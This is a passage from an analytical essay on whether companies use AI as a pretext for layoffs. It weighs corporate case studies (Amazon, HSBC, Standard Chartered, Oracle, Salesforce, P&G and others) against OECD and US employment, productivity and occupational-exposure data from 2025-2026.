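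Amazon has changed its explanation for shrinking its office workforce. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected fewer office workers because of "efficiency gains from using AI extensively". In October Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs, and Jassy said the decision was about culture and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). When it cut 16,000 more in January, Amazon (2026) again told employees that it wanted fewer layers and less bureaucracy. DW puts the two rounds together at around 30,000 jobs, about one in twelve of the 350,000 corporate employees reported in Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*.

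If Amazon used AI as a cover for its job cuts, over-hiring is a more likely underlying reason than weak results. In the third quarter of 2025, its sales rose 12% to $180 billion and its operating income was $17.4 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs*. Its workforce grew from 798,000 in 2019 to about 1.5 million in 2025, and CEO Andy Jassy said that a company growing that fast ends up with a lot more people and layers. Most of those employees work in warehouses, though, so the total doesn't show how overstaffed the offices were.

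Amazon too may have cut jobs partly to help pay for investment. It planned more than $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 60% on the year before. At the same assumed $300,000 a job, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $9 billion, or about 4.5% of that spending. Amazon's head of personnel, Beth Galetti, told staff that broad cuts every few months were "not our plan".

Amazon doesn't fit Machuel's theory well. Jassy could easily have blamed AI, since he had predicted AI-related cuts in writing four months earlier, but he chose not to. Companies may also have reasons to play down AI's role. Telling 350,000 office workers that software threatens their jobs is bad for morale and may attract politicians' attention. So neither an announcement that AI played a part in job cuts nor a denial proves whether it did.

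### HSBC and Standard Chartered

HSBC began appearing in these lists before it had announced an AI layoff. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *HSBC ‘mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul’* (2026) reported that the bank was considering changes that could affect around 20,000 roles, about 10% of its workforce, over three to five years. The sources were unnamed, and HSBC had made no final decision. Some of the reduction might come from selling businesses or not replacing people who left.

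The reductions HSBC had made were smaller. Its worldwide headcount fell by 5,143 in the eighteen months to June 2026, including 2,559 in the last six months, according to *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條. The bank said it was continuing to simplify its structure, as its chief executive, Georges Elhedery, had been doing since he took over in 2024.

If HSBC kept losing 2,559 people every half-year, it would have 20,000 fewer in just under four years, which is in the middle of the period Bloomberg reported. So the bank could complete its "AI-fueled" overhaul without shrinking any faster than it already was. AI may still account for some of the cuts, and HSBC's finance chief, Pam Kaur, named customer service centres, identity checks and transaction monitoring as places where the bank could save money. But it would be odd to attribute all 20,000 to AI when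 ordinary restructuring had already been cutting jobs at the same pace.

HSBC was not in trouble either, as its share price had more than doubled under Elhedery and it expected to reach a $1.5 billion savings target six months early. In May, Elhedery told investors that generative AI "will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs" and that the task was to bring 200,000 colleagues along, according to The Star's *HSBC says AI will destroy and create new jobs* (2026). HSBC was also hiring a little, and said in July that it would take on more than 100 AI specialists and 100 wealth managers in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *HSBC to hire 100 AI specialists, 100 wealth managers* (2026).

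Of the four chief executives, only Standard Chartered's Bill Winters plainly said that technology would replace people. On 19 May 2026 the bank said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. It had just over 52,000 people in such roles, so 15% comes to about 7,800. Winters told reporters that this was "not cost-cutting" and that the bank was replacing "in some cases lower-value human capital" with investment, according to Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026). He expected the biggest effect in back-office centres in Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw.

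The remark caused an outcry. According to Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026), Winters wrote to staff that the press had quoted him out of context and that any lost roles reflected "changes in the work, not the value of our people". He softened his tone but kept the plan and still attributed it to AI.

Standard Chartered (2026) was more guarded in its formal announcement. It tied the job cuts to productivity and "disciplined workforce planning" and listed AI separately, as one of several ways to streamline its processes. It also aimed to reduce costs from 63% of income to about 57% by 2028, which is slightly at odds with "not cost-cutting".

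Another of its targets was to raise income per employee by about 20% by 2028. That sounds like a lot of automation, but the bank also expected its income to grow by 5 to 7% a year from 2025. At 6% a year:

1.06 × 1.06 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19

Income would rise by 19% in three years, so Standard Chartered could almost reach the target without reducing its total staff. Either the bank plans to make most of the cuts after 2028, or it plans to hire elsewhere, or it has set an easy target. Analysts did find its new targets conservative.

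None of this shows that Winters's explanation was a pretext. The bank had met its 2026 targets a year early and its shares had risen 65% in twelve months, so it had little to cover up by citing AI. The cuts are best described as made in anticipation of software taking over the work, and nobody can check before 2030 whether it has.

### Block, Oracle and Salesforce

Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, made one of the bluntest claims that AI can replace workers when he cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more", he said, The Irish Times reported. The words "we're building" leave it unclear how much the tools could do at the time of the layoffs. Block's share price rose considerably afterwards, so Dorsey had a motive to talk up AI, though he may also have believed what he said.

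Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, made the largest cut of any single company among these cases in 2026, eliminating 21,000 jobs because of increased investment in AI. That suggests it cut jobs to help pay for AI. But one of the people dismissed, a strategist whom the Financial Times called Lindsay, described something closer to cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI would do. She said managers had pressed staff to use AI and "were using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

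Machuel relies partly on testimony from dismissed people, and Lindsay's account shows the value and weakness of such testimony. She knows what her managers asked her to do with AI, which an economist working from data doesn't, but she can't see the budget they used when deciding to cut her job. Her account also counts against Machuel's conclusion.

Salesforce, which cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025, is the most likely case of AI actually replacing workers. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, cited it as an example of automation already reaching customer service. Companies have reason to automate support because it employs many people, they regard it mainly as a cost, and many customers ask the same questions. Leggett said she increasingly saw boards mandating the automation of "vast swathes" of these jobs. These mandates are evidence of what directors want, but the software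 may not be able to do the work.

Salesforce also sells AI agents for customer service. That makes its claim more believable, because it has the tools and knows how to use them. But it also has a reason to tell clients that it needs 4,000 fewer support staff, whatever its shareholders think, because the layoffs help advertise its software.

### Procter & Gamble's November plan

On 19 November 2026, Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut 20 to 30% of its manufacturing and shipping jobs by 2030, which would be roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. Those areas employed 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to an earlier company filing cited in trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The total could be somewhat higher because the company said the cuts would include contractors.

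Procter & Gamble attributed the job cuts to automation. Luc Reynaert, its head of product supply, said that the supply chain was becoming more automated and that success depended on workers with the skills to "scale and optimize these technologies", according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Some of that technology may be AI, but much of it could be conveyor belts and robots of a kind that factories have installed for decades. The plan is part of Supply 3.0, a programme the company had been running for several years. The company expected productivity savings of $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly from the job cuts.

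Procter & Gamble's sales were healthy, with organic growth of 4% in the quarter to September, so this too looks like anticipation by a company in decent shape. Thirty per cent of 52,000 is 15,600, close to the 15,790 cuts that Challenger recorded for Ohio in November. If the Ohio figure comes from this plan, Challenger probably took the top of the company's range and included jobs in 35 countries. It may also have attributed a plan for factory automation to AI, so any cover story may not be Procter & Gamble's own.

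### How the eight cases sort

Placing each company takes some guesswork:

| Company | Jobs | What the company said about AI | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4,800 | Not replacing these roles | Restructuring, some funding |
| Amazon | about 30,000 | Expected AI cuts, then denied that these were AI cuts | Removing layers, perhaps some funding |
| HSBC | 5,143 gone, about 20,000 under discussion | Will destroy and create jobs | Restructuring so far, anticipation later |
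| Standard Chartered | about 7,800 by 2030 | Will replace some roles | Anticipation |
| Block | 4,000 | A smaller team can do more | Replacement or anticipation |
| Oracle | 21,000 | Cited AI investment | Funding |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | Cited AI, at least in part | Replacement, probably |
| Procter & Gamble | 10,400 to 15,600 by 2030 | Spoke of automation | Anticipation |

No company here clearly fits Machuel's description of a firm in difficulty that hides behind AI. The weakest business in the group was Xbox, and its head said so publicly. But only Salesforce and perhaps Block look like companies where software had already taken over much of the work. Most of the job cuts in the table were at companies that were reorganising, saving money to spend on AI or betting on what it would do by 2030.

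However, eight famous employers are not a representative sample, because they can be candid at little risk. An average software company with falling sales has far more reason to use AI as an excuse for job cuts, and gets much less attention from reporters when it does.

### Whether investors reward an AI explanation

The usual explanation of why companies would blame AI for job cuts comes from Oxford Economics, the consultancy that surveyed executives for Adecco's 2024 report. In a January 2026 briefing reported by Lichtenberg, it said it suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as good news, because attributing them to AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than citing weak demand or past overhiring.

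Attributing job cuts to AI can help a company's share price more than other explanations, because the price depends on the profits investors expect. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs, which saves the same amount in wages whatever the reason. If the chief executive says customers are leaving, investors expect lower sales. If the chief executive says the company hired 1,000 people too many in 2021, investors wonder what other mistakes it made. If the chief executive says software now does the work, investors expect costs to fall permanently and sales to stay the same.

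Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that many job cuts were an attempt to "impress" investors. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also thinks companies blame AI for thin margins caused by cautious consumers and geopolitical tension.

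The Financial Times looked at a year of AI-related layoff announcements and found in August 2026 that the company's share price rose the next day in fewer than half of cases. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by almost 10%, though Block and the network equipment maker Cisco did well. Standard Chartered's shares fell 0.5% on the morning of its announcement, and HSBC's fell 2.3% after the Bloomberg report.

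This is good evidence against the idea that investors reliably reward AI layoffs. It is much weaker evidence about companies' motives, since people act on what they expect to happen. Cappelli described how investors used to reward layoffs, so companies announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, until investors caught on and stopped bidding up the shares. Just before investors caught on, companies had the same motive as when the announcements had raised share prices. CME Group notes that some of the jobs in Challenger's count are vacancies that employers had planned or never filled, so phantom cuts are still possible.

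The returns also don't show how share prices would have moved if companies hadn't attributed the cuts to AI. If a company's shares fall 4% after an announcement that credits AI, but would have fallen 9% after an admission of weak sales, the excuse has limited the fall, even though it would be a failure by the Financial Times's measure.

The choice of companies also biases the comparison. Many of the layoffs came from software companies whose shares had already fallen in a sell-off earlier in 2026, when investors feared that AI would take some of their business. These companies could easily have trailed the Nasdaq without any layoffs. A better test would take companies with similar finances and similar job cuts, and compare the share prices of those that blamed AI with the share prices of those that blamed something else.

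### What productivity figures can show

Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and generally it wasn't.

Productivity here is roughly output per worker. Take 1,000 workers who each produce 100 units, and let software replace 50 of them without any loss of output:

before: 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 units per worker

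after: 100,000 ÷ 950 ≈ 105.3 units per worker

Productivity rises by about 5%. If this were happening across an economy, statisticians would notice.

The argument holds only if output doesn't fall after the cuts, the savings appear soon, and the displaced workers don't end up in much less productive jobs. Oxford Economics accepts that gains from new technology often take years to arrive. If the 50 people in the example all find work in which they produce 40 units each, total output is 102,000 from 1,000 workers, and productivity rises by only 2%. A weak economy can also hide a productivity gain, because companies tend to keep some workers on when sales fall.

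More recent US figures count against Oxford Economics' view because they show output growing with barely more workers, which is roughly what the test was looking for. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, calculated that US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and thought that AI's benefits were beginning to show, according to Rogelberg. A revision had reduced the jobs gained to 181,000, while estimates put fourth-quarter output growth at 3.7%.

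But faster productivity growth does not show that AI is replacing workers. Productivity also rises when AI helps workers get more done and nobody loses a job, and one good year can have several causes unrelated to AI. The test is more useful when productivity is flat, because that is hard to reconcile with mass replacement.

The Oxford Economics test can also detect replacement only on a very large scale. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so for replacement alone to add a percentage point to productivity, software would have to do the work of about 1.6 million people. Employers attributed some 142,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Even if software had taken over all of that work, national productivity would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to pick out of the data. The figures would look the same if every one of those attributions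 had been a pretext. Oxford Economics gives a fair reason to doubt mass replacement up to early 2026, but its test can't show whether companies are lying about their layoffs.

### Exaggeration and real displacement

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was both "some AI washing", in which companies blamed AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", and "some real displacement". He did not know the proportions. His remark about AI washing deserves more weight than his prediction that the real effects would become "palpable" within a few years, because he sells the technology and has little to gain from admitting that its effects are exaggerated.

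Frey went further and said he had seen no compelling evidence that the companies announcing these cuts were automating much work. Executives continue to attribute job cuts to AI. In April, Evan Spiegel of Snap, which makes Snapchat, cited AI when he cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of the staff.

The sceptics and the people who report real displacement are partly talking about different jobs. Leggett was describing customer service, where software can sometimes handle a request from start to finish. Frey was describing the big corporate announcements of job cuts, which also cover salespeople, managers and game developers. AI could be replacing many support staff yet have little to do with most of the announced cuts.

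Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, doesn't find the big layoff announcements credible, but she thinks AI is behind much of the fall in hiring, because people can do "a little bit more with less" and companies have been able to recruit fewer of them. If she is right, Machuel could be correct that companies use AI as a cover for job cuts and still underestimate its effect on the demand for workers.

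Statistics on occupations have not shown whether companies use AI as a cover for job cuts. The Yale Budget Lab found that layoffs in the US information sector had been rising since December 2025, but it could not link the rise directly to AI. Any study that sorts workers by how exposed their occupation is to AI has difficulty identifying why they lost their jobs. If two companies each dismiss 200 programmers in the same month, one because software writes the code and the other because it lost its biggest customer, the programmers will look identical in the data.

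### What would settle a single case

A company usually has the figures that would show whether it is using AI as a cover for job cuts. Suppose 1,000 support staff handle 500,000 queries a month, or 500 each. The company dismisses 400 of them and attributes the cuts to AI. At the old pace, the remaining 600 can handle 300,000 queries, which leaves 200,000 to account for.

If software resolves those 200,000 queries, it has replaced people. It has also replaced people, though less obviously, if the remaining staff each handle more queries because AI drafts their replies. If a contractor in another country takes over the queries, AI was a pretext. If the queries have disappeared because customers left, the company had a sales problem. If the queries pile up unanswered, managers overestimated the software, and the company will probably have to hire again.

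Timing also helps show whether AI replaced the workers. If software was already resolving 200,000 queries a month before the layoffs, that is strong evidence that it did. A trial that began the week after suggests, at best, that the company expected AI to do the work later. Outsiders can also check job adverts over the next year or two. A company weakens its claim that AI replaced the workers if it quietly advertises the same posts again or signs a large outsourcing contract.

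Establishing that a company cut jobs to fund AI is harder, because the evidence would have to show what managers would have done with a smaller AI budget. Internal planning papers might show this if managers compared different budgets before choosing whom to dismiss. Companies rarely publish such papers, but a court can order a company to produce them when dismissed workers sue.

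## What employment and unemployment figures can show

Adecco's first argument is that if AI were destroying work on a large scale, fewer people would have jobs, whatever reasons employers gave for cutting them. Adecco points to a record employment rate of 72.1% in the OECD countries and an unemployment rate of 4.9%. Both figures are correct, and a collapse in employment by the spring of 2026 would have shown up in them. Smaller losses might not have, including some that would be very serious for the people affected.

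### Where the two rates come from

The OECD (2026) published both figures in July in its *Employment Outlook*, a yearly report on its members' labour markets. The employment rate is for the first quarter of 2026 and covers people aged 15 to 64. The unemployment rate is for May.

The 72.1% employment rate is a simple average of 38 national rates, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States, whereas the OECD weights each country's unemployment rate by the size of its labour force. The employment rate for all the OECD countries taken together is lower, at 70.3% in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026). Adecco's claim still holds on this measure, because the OECD's *Labour Market Situation* (2025) called 70.3% a record too. But the rate was also 70.3% a year earlier, so it had stopped rising.

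The employment and unemployment rates are averaged differently, so combining them is only approximate. The OECD's simple average for labour force participation, the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one, is 76.7%. So of 1,000 working-age people, 721 have a job and 46 are looking for one, rather than the 37 that an unemployment rate of 4.9% implies. Unemployment in the average member country is therefore closer to 6%.

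The longer history of the unemployment rate favours Adecco's claim. In the table below, the 2013 and 2016 figures come from RTTNews' *OECD Jobless Rate Falls In October*, and the record low comes from the OECD's *Labour market situation* (2026). The table omits the pandemic spike of 2020.

| Month | OECD unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| January 2013 (peak) | 8.1% |
| October 2016 | 6.2% |
| June 2023 (record low) | 4.8% |
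| May 2025 | 4.9% |
| February 2026 | 5.0% |
| May 2026 | 4.9% |

The record low came seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and the rate has barely moved since.

Other figures show some weakening. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the median unemployment rate among member countries rose from 5.4% to 5.7%, and unemployment was rising in about two thirds of them. Total employment reached 670 million in May 2026, according to an OECD press release (2026). A year earlier it was 668 million, according to Portugal Global's *The OECD Employment Outlook 2025* (2025), so it grew by about 0.3%. The OECD had expected growth of 1.1% for 2025. In August, Jobs and Skills Australia's *International Labour Market Update* (2026) described conditions as weakening across the OECD economies. The employment rate is at a record high, as claimed, but it could still be about to fall.

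### What the OECD makes of AI

The OECD gives several possible reasons for the weakening. Wages have caught up with prices in many countries, which makes workers more expensive again, and firms are less inclined to keep staff they don't need. The OECD also says that companies' use of generative AI "may have begun to automate certain jobs", but finds little evidence of this so far.

In one test, the OECD compared online job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models with those in the least exposed fifth. It used LinkedIn data on the hiring of people with AI skills to estimate that firms started using these models heavily between mid-2023 and early 2024, depending on the country. If the models were displacing workers, adverts for the most exposed occupations should have started to fall behind the others at about that time.

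The OECD found no such break in the United States, Canada, Australia or the European Union. Job adverts for occupations exposed to AI fell in the pandemic, recovered, and fell again when inflation and interest rates rose, which looks like ordinary sensitivity to the economy. The OECD reached a similar view of young people's difficulty finding work.

This is decent evidence against a sudden shock but weaker evidence against a gradual one, because companies take years to learn to use software, and an effect that grew slightly each quarter would have no visible starting date. Hiring of AI specialists is also a rough measure of everyone else's use of AI. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary and warns that broad averages may hide substantial effects in particular occupations.

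### The American figures up to November

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 4 December 2026 that payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau also lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. It cut September's gain from an initial 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026).

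Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, down from 4.3% in March. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and said he did not care about the payrolls.

The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so some of the contradiction is probably noise. The rest reflects how many people want work. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker said in the article that this was enough to keep unemployment from rising, given almost no net immigration. The average for 2026 as a whole was 71,000 a month.

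In November the labour force shrank by 178,000. The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point, which, with 6.9 million people unemployed, means about 190,000 fewer unemployed. On balance, nearly all of that fall came from people leaving the labour force, and the number at work hardly rose.

Rainey also reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year, but this is probably a statistical artefact rather than a sign of many people giving up looking for work. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the Bureau adopts new population estimates every January without revising the earlier months, so the series jumps. In an experimental version that removes the jump, the labour force grew by 337,000. Berger, an economist who writes on the labour market, thinks the market is slowly improving and that November was an ordinary bad month for payrolls.

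The fall in American unemployment between March and November, a period that included the record month for AI-attributed cuts, gives Machuel's claim some support. But a low unemployment rate is weaker evidence when the labour force hardly grows. Employers could then stop adding jobs altogether and the rate would stay where it was, whereas it would soon rise if there were a million new jobseekers a year.

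### How a total hides losses

Suppose one group of occupations accounts for 2% of all jobs, AI eliminates a fifth of those jobs, and none of the people who lose them finds another.

jobs lost as a share of all jobs: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%

employment rate afterwards: 72.1% × (1 − 0.004) ≈ 71.8%

This would be catastrophic for the occupations concerned, putting about 2.7 million people across the OECD permanently out of work. If they all kept looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.9% to about 5.3%. If half of them gave up, it would rise to about 5.1%. The press release would still show an employment rate of roughly 72% and an unemployment rate of roughly 5%.

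Even that small fall might not appear in total employment. The OECD expects employment to grow by 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027, or about 6 million jobs over the two years. If the 2.7 million losses were spread over the same period and subtracted from that growth, total employment would still rise.

About two thirds of the rise in the average OECD employment rate between early 2024 and early 2026 came from people aged 55 to 64, and the rest came from people aged 25 to 54. The rate fell among people under 25. Employment among older people has been rising for two decades, so AI has little to do with it. A 61-year-old who puts off retiring raises the employment rate as much as a 24-year-old who finds a job, so employers could want fewer new workers for years while the overall rate kept reaching new highs.

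In the American figures, ageing has the opposite effect. The commonly reported ratio of employment to population, 59.3% in November, includes everyone aged 16 or over, so it falls as people retire even if nobody loses a job. Berger uses the ratio for people of prime working age, which is a better measure for this purpose and was unchanged at 80.7%.

The OECD (2026) looked at regions hit by earlier shocks, including cheap imports and digital technology. Total employment in a region often held up over the medium term because new businesses hired people, but many of those who had lost their jobs were not among the people hired. They stayed unemployed for a long time or stopped looking for work and so left the labour force. These regional economies replaced lost jobs, much as Adecco expects to happen with AI, yet many displaced workers still fared badly.

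Both rates count a person with a few hours of paid work a week as employed, so underemployment could hide displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the number of Americans working part-time because they could not get full-time work rose by 339,000 in October 2026, to 4.8 million. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reports that the number then fell by 8%, which more than reversed the increase. These figures show no sign of a steady rise in underemployment.

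Employment figures don't measure pay, so a bookkeeper who loses her job and finds a worse-paid one in a shop still counts as employed. In the year to November, American hourly pay rose by 3.0% and prices by about 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before. In about a third of OECD countries, wages after inflation were still below their early 2021 level. In July, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said employment was at "record highs" and unemployment "near historic lows". He added that workers' purchasing power was not keeping up. About two weeks later, Adecco described employment and unemployment in almost the same words but left out the point about purchasing power.

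Trade unions made the same complaint. In *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026), a response from TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, Veronica Nilsson said that low unemployment "means little in itself" if too many jobs are insecure or underpaid. This is a fair objection to using the two rates to measure how workers are doing, but it is not evidence about AI, since the big loss of purchasing power came from the inflation that began in 2021.

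Employment figures can react late because companies do not always dismiss people when they run out of work for them. The OECD tracks this in Europe through the share of firms that expect their output to fall over the next three months but do not plan to cut staff. That share has declined since early 2023, but in two thirds of the countries it was still above its pre-pandemic level. A company already keeping spare staff may well keep a few more whose work AI now does, at least until its next bad year.

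Spending on AI also creates jobs. American factories added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to massive investment in AI. Employment totals therefore combine jobs created by building AI with any jobs lost through its use. Any such losses would last longer than the spending that supports the building jobs.

### Few layoffs and little hiring

The change in employment is the number of people who start jobs minus the number who leave them. In October 2026, American employers hired 5.365 million people, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and about 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The difference was small, and it could have been just as small if both figures had been much higher or much lower.

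Suppose two towns have 1,000 jobs each. In the first, 45 people leave their jobs every month and employers hire 45. In the second, 33 leave and employers hire 33. Employment is flat in both, but someone looking for work in the second town has about a quarter fewer chances to be hired each month. Layoff figures will not show this difference.

The United States has been more like the second town. The OECD noted in July that US hiring had fallen to its lowest level in a decade, and in October the hiring rate was 3.4% of employment while the layoff rate was only about 1%. In *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab blames this "low-hire, low-fire" market on political uncertainty, the after-effects of the pandemic hiring surge, and higher interest rates. Low hiring also partly sustains itself, because people who doubt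 that they can find another job don't quit, so employers don't need to replace them.

Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who thinks that AI lets companies recruit fewer people, gives it a much larger part. A small gain in productivity can have a large effect on hiring. At the American rate, a company with 1,000 employees hires about 34 people a month, or 408 a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Suppose that AI makes everyone 5% more productive and that sales stay the same:

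staff needed: 1,000 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 952

fewer hires that year: 48 out of 408, or about 12%

The company dismisses nobody and its workforce shrinks by less than 5%, but it offers jobseekers an eighth fewer vacancies. If its sales also rise by 5%, the effect disappears. Simon's explanation therefore holds only if, in enough companies to matter, AI raises output per worker faster than customer demand grows.

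Personnel managers also see AI's effects more in merged roles and "hiring avoidance" than in layoffs, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review of the evidence by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). McEntarfer ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

The latest vacancy figures don't fit well with Simon's view. Openings were 4.6% of all posts in October, up from a low of 4% in December 2025, though far below the peak of 7.5% in March 2022. Irwin found that finance and professional services, where AI ought to be reducing the need for staff, led October's openings. There was more than one opening for each unemployed American.

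Vacancies, however, show only that employers intend to hire. Openings rose by 214,000 in October while hires fell by 104,000. Employers may take a few months to fill the new posts, or they may be in no hurry to hire. If hiring in finance and professional services picks up in early 2027, it will be hard to argue that AI is holding it down. Elsewhere, the job market has become slacker. Only five of the 27 countries the OECD compared had more vacancies per unemployed person in early 2026 than a year earlier.

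### Sorting workers by exposure to AI

Economists cannot separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or immigration using total employment and unemployment figures, so they compare occupations. If AI is displacing people, workers in AI-exposed occupations should be doing worse than other workers. To make this comparison, economists need a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI.

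*The OECD AI exposure measure* rates what AI systems can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains and what each occupation requires in the same domains. The smaller the gap between the two, the higher the occupation's exposure score.

In a simplified example with three domains and invented numbers, AI reaches level 4 in language, 3 in problem-solving and 1 in handling objects. An invoice clerk's job requires levels 3, 2 and 1, so AI meets every requirement, the gap is zero and the clerk is highly exposed. A plumber's job requires 2, 3 and 5, so AI falls four levels short in handling objects and the plumber is not highly exposed. The score doesn't show what the clerk's employer would do with the time saved.

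SIEPR used a different score, which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, to sort American workers into fifths. It then followed each group's unemployment rate in the government's household survey:

| Group of workers | Rise in unemployment rate since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 0.77 points |
| Least exposed fifth | 0.85 points |

Unemployment rose slightly less among the workers whom AI should have hurt most, but the gap of 0.08 percentage points is too small to show that AI protected them. Each fifth of the workforce has around 32 million people, so the gap is about 26,000 people, which a household survey cannot reliably distinguish from zero. It is more likely that the labour market softened for everyone.

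The same arithmetic gives an idea of what this test could detect. Suppose that the roughly 142,000 AI-attributed cuts of January to November 2026 all fell on the most exposed fifth, that AI really took those jobs, and that everyone who lost one was still looking:

142,000 ÷ 32,000,000 ≈ 0.44 points

Most people who lose a job find another within months. If a third were still looking at any one time, the effect would be about 0.15 points. SIEPR's result is therefore strong evidence that AI has not put millions out of work, but it is also consistent with AI having caused every 2026 job cut attributed to it.

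The figures can also miss losses in other ways. A translator who becomes a bus driver counts as an employed bus driver. One who retires early at 58 is not counted as unemployed. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so she does not fall into any of the fifths. Other events can also affect the least exposed workers. If high interest rates hit builders in the same years that AI hit clerks, both groups could do worse by similar amounts, and the comparison would show no difference.

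### The Yale Budget Lab and Adecco's unnamed analysis

The Yale Budget Lab asks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. A common measure of such change is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. It equals half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs. If office work goes from 40% to 37% of employment, care from 35% to 37% and transport from 25% to 26%, the changes add up to 6 percentage points and the measure is 3%.

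With Brookings, a Washington research institute, the lab first applied this approach to the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* says that if AI were automating jobs at scale, there should have been fewer people in the jobs most at risk. Instead, NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed largely steady, and that exposure among the unemployed showed no upward trend. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) notes that the faster change began before AI was widely used at work.

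The lab repeats the analysis as new data arrive. Rogelberg reported that in early 2026 it again found stability, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. In its most recent update, from June, the lab found only a modest effect on employment, with both measures still stable, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

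This update is probably the "analysis on the U.S. from June 2026" that Adecco Group cites without naming in its press release. The month matches, and the lab tracks the share of employment in AI-exposed jobs, which is the subject of the finding Adecco cites. Another American study from June, which Simon co-wrote, fits less well because it is about what individual firms spend on AI.

If Yale is the source, Adecco has described the result correctly but drawn a stronger conclusion than it supports. The group of AI-exposed jobs is so broad that gains in one occupation can offset losses in another. SIEPR reports that adverts for software developers, who are among the most exposed workers, grew faster over the past year than adverts for other occupations. Growth in software development could offset many lost jobs for translators or claims handlers. The measure of occupational mix is also insensitive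 to changes in small groups. In the example where occupations with 2% of jobs shrink by a fifth, it would move by about 0.4 points.

Some researchers do find that AI-exposed occupations as a whole have done badly. According to SIEPR, two recent papers date the fall in hiring for these occupations to the months after the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One is *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated Before ChatGPT*, a January 2026 study by Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues. One explanation, from the OECD, is that exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, where companies cut hiring quickly when borrowing gets expensive or the outlook is uncertain.

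Anyone who measures the change from November 2022 can therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI. The study also complicates Simon's view that AI has caused much of the weak hiring, because the weakness came first. She could still be right about the later years if interest rates started the decline and AI has since helped prolong it.

Gimbel expects the next big test to come with a recession, when companies under pressure have more reason to adopt AI widely. She would look for large shifts in the mix of jobs and for longer unemployment among people from exposed occupations. However, the median length of unemployment can rise even when long-term unemployment does not. In November 2026 the median American jobseeker had been looking for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and some commentators took this as a bad sign. Berger found that the median had risen because fewer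 people had only just started looking, while the number unemployed for 15 weeks or more had not changed over the year.

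## What happens to staff numbers at firms that adopt AI

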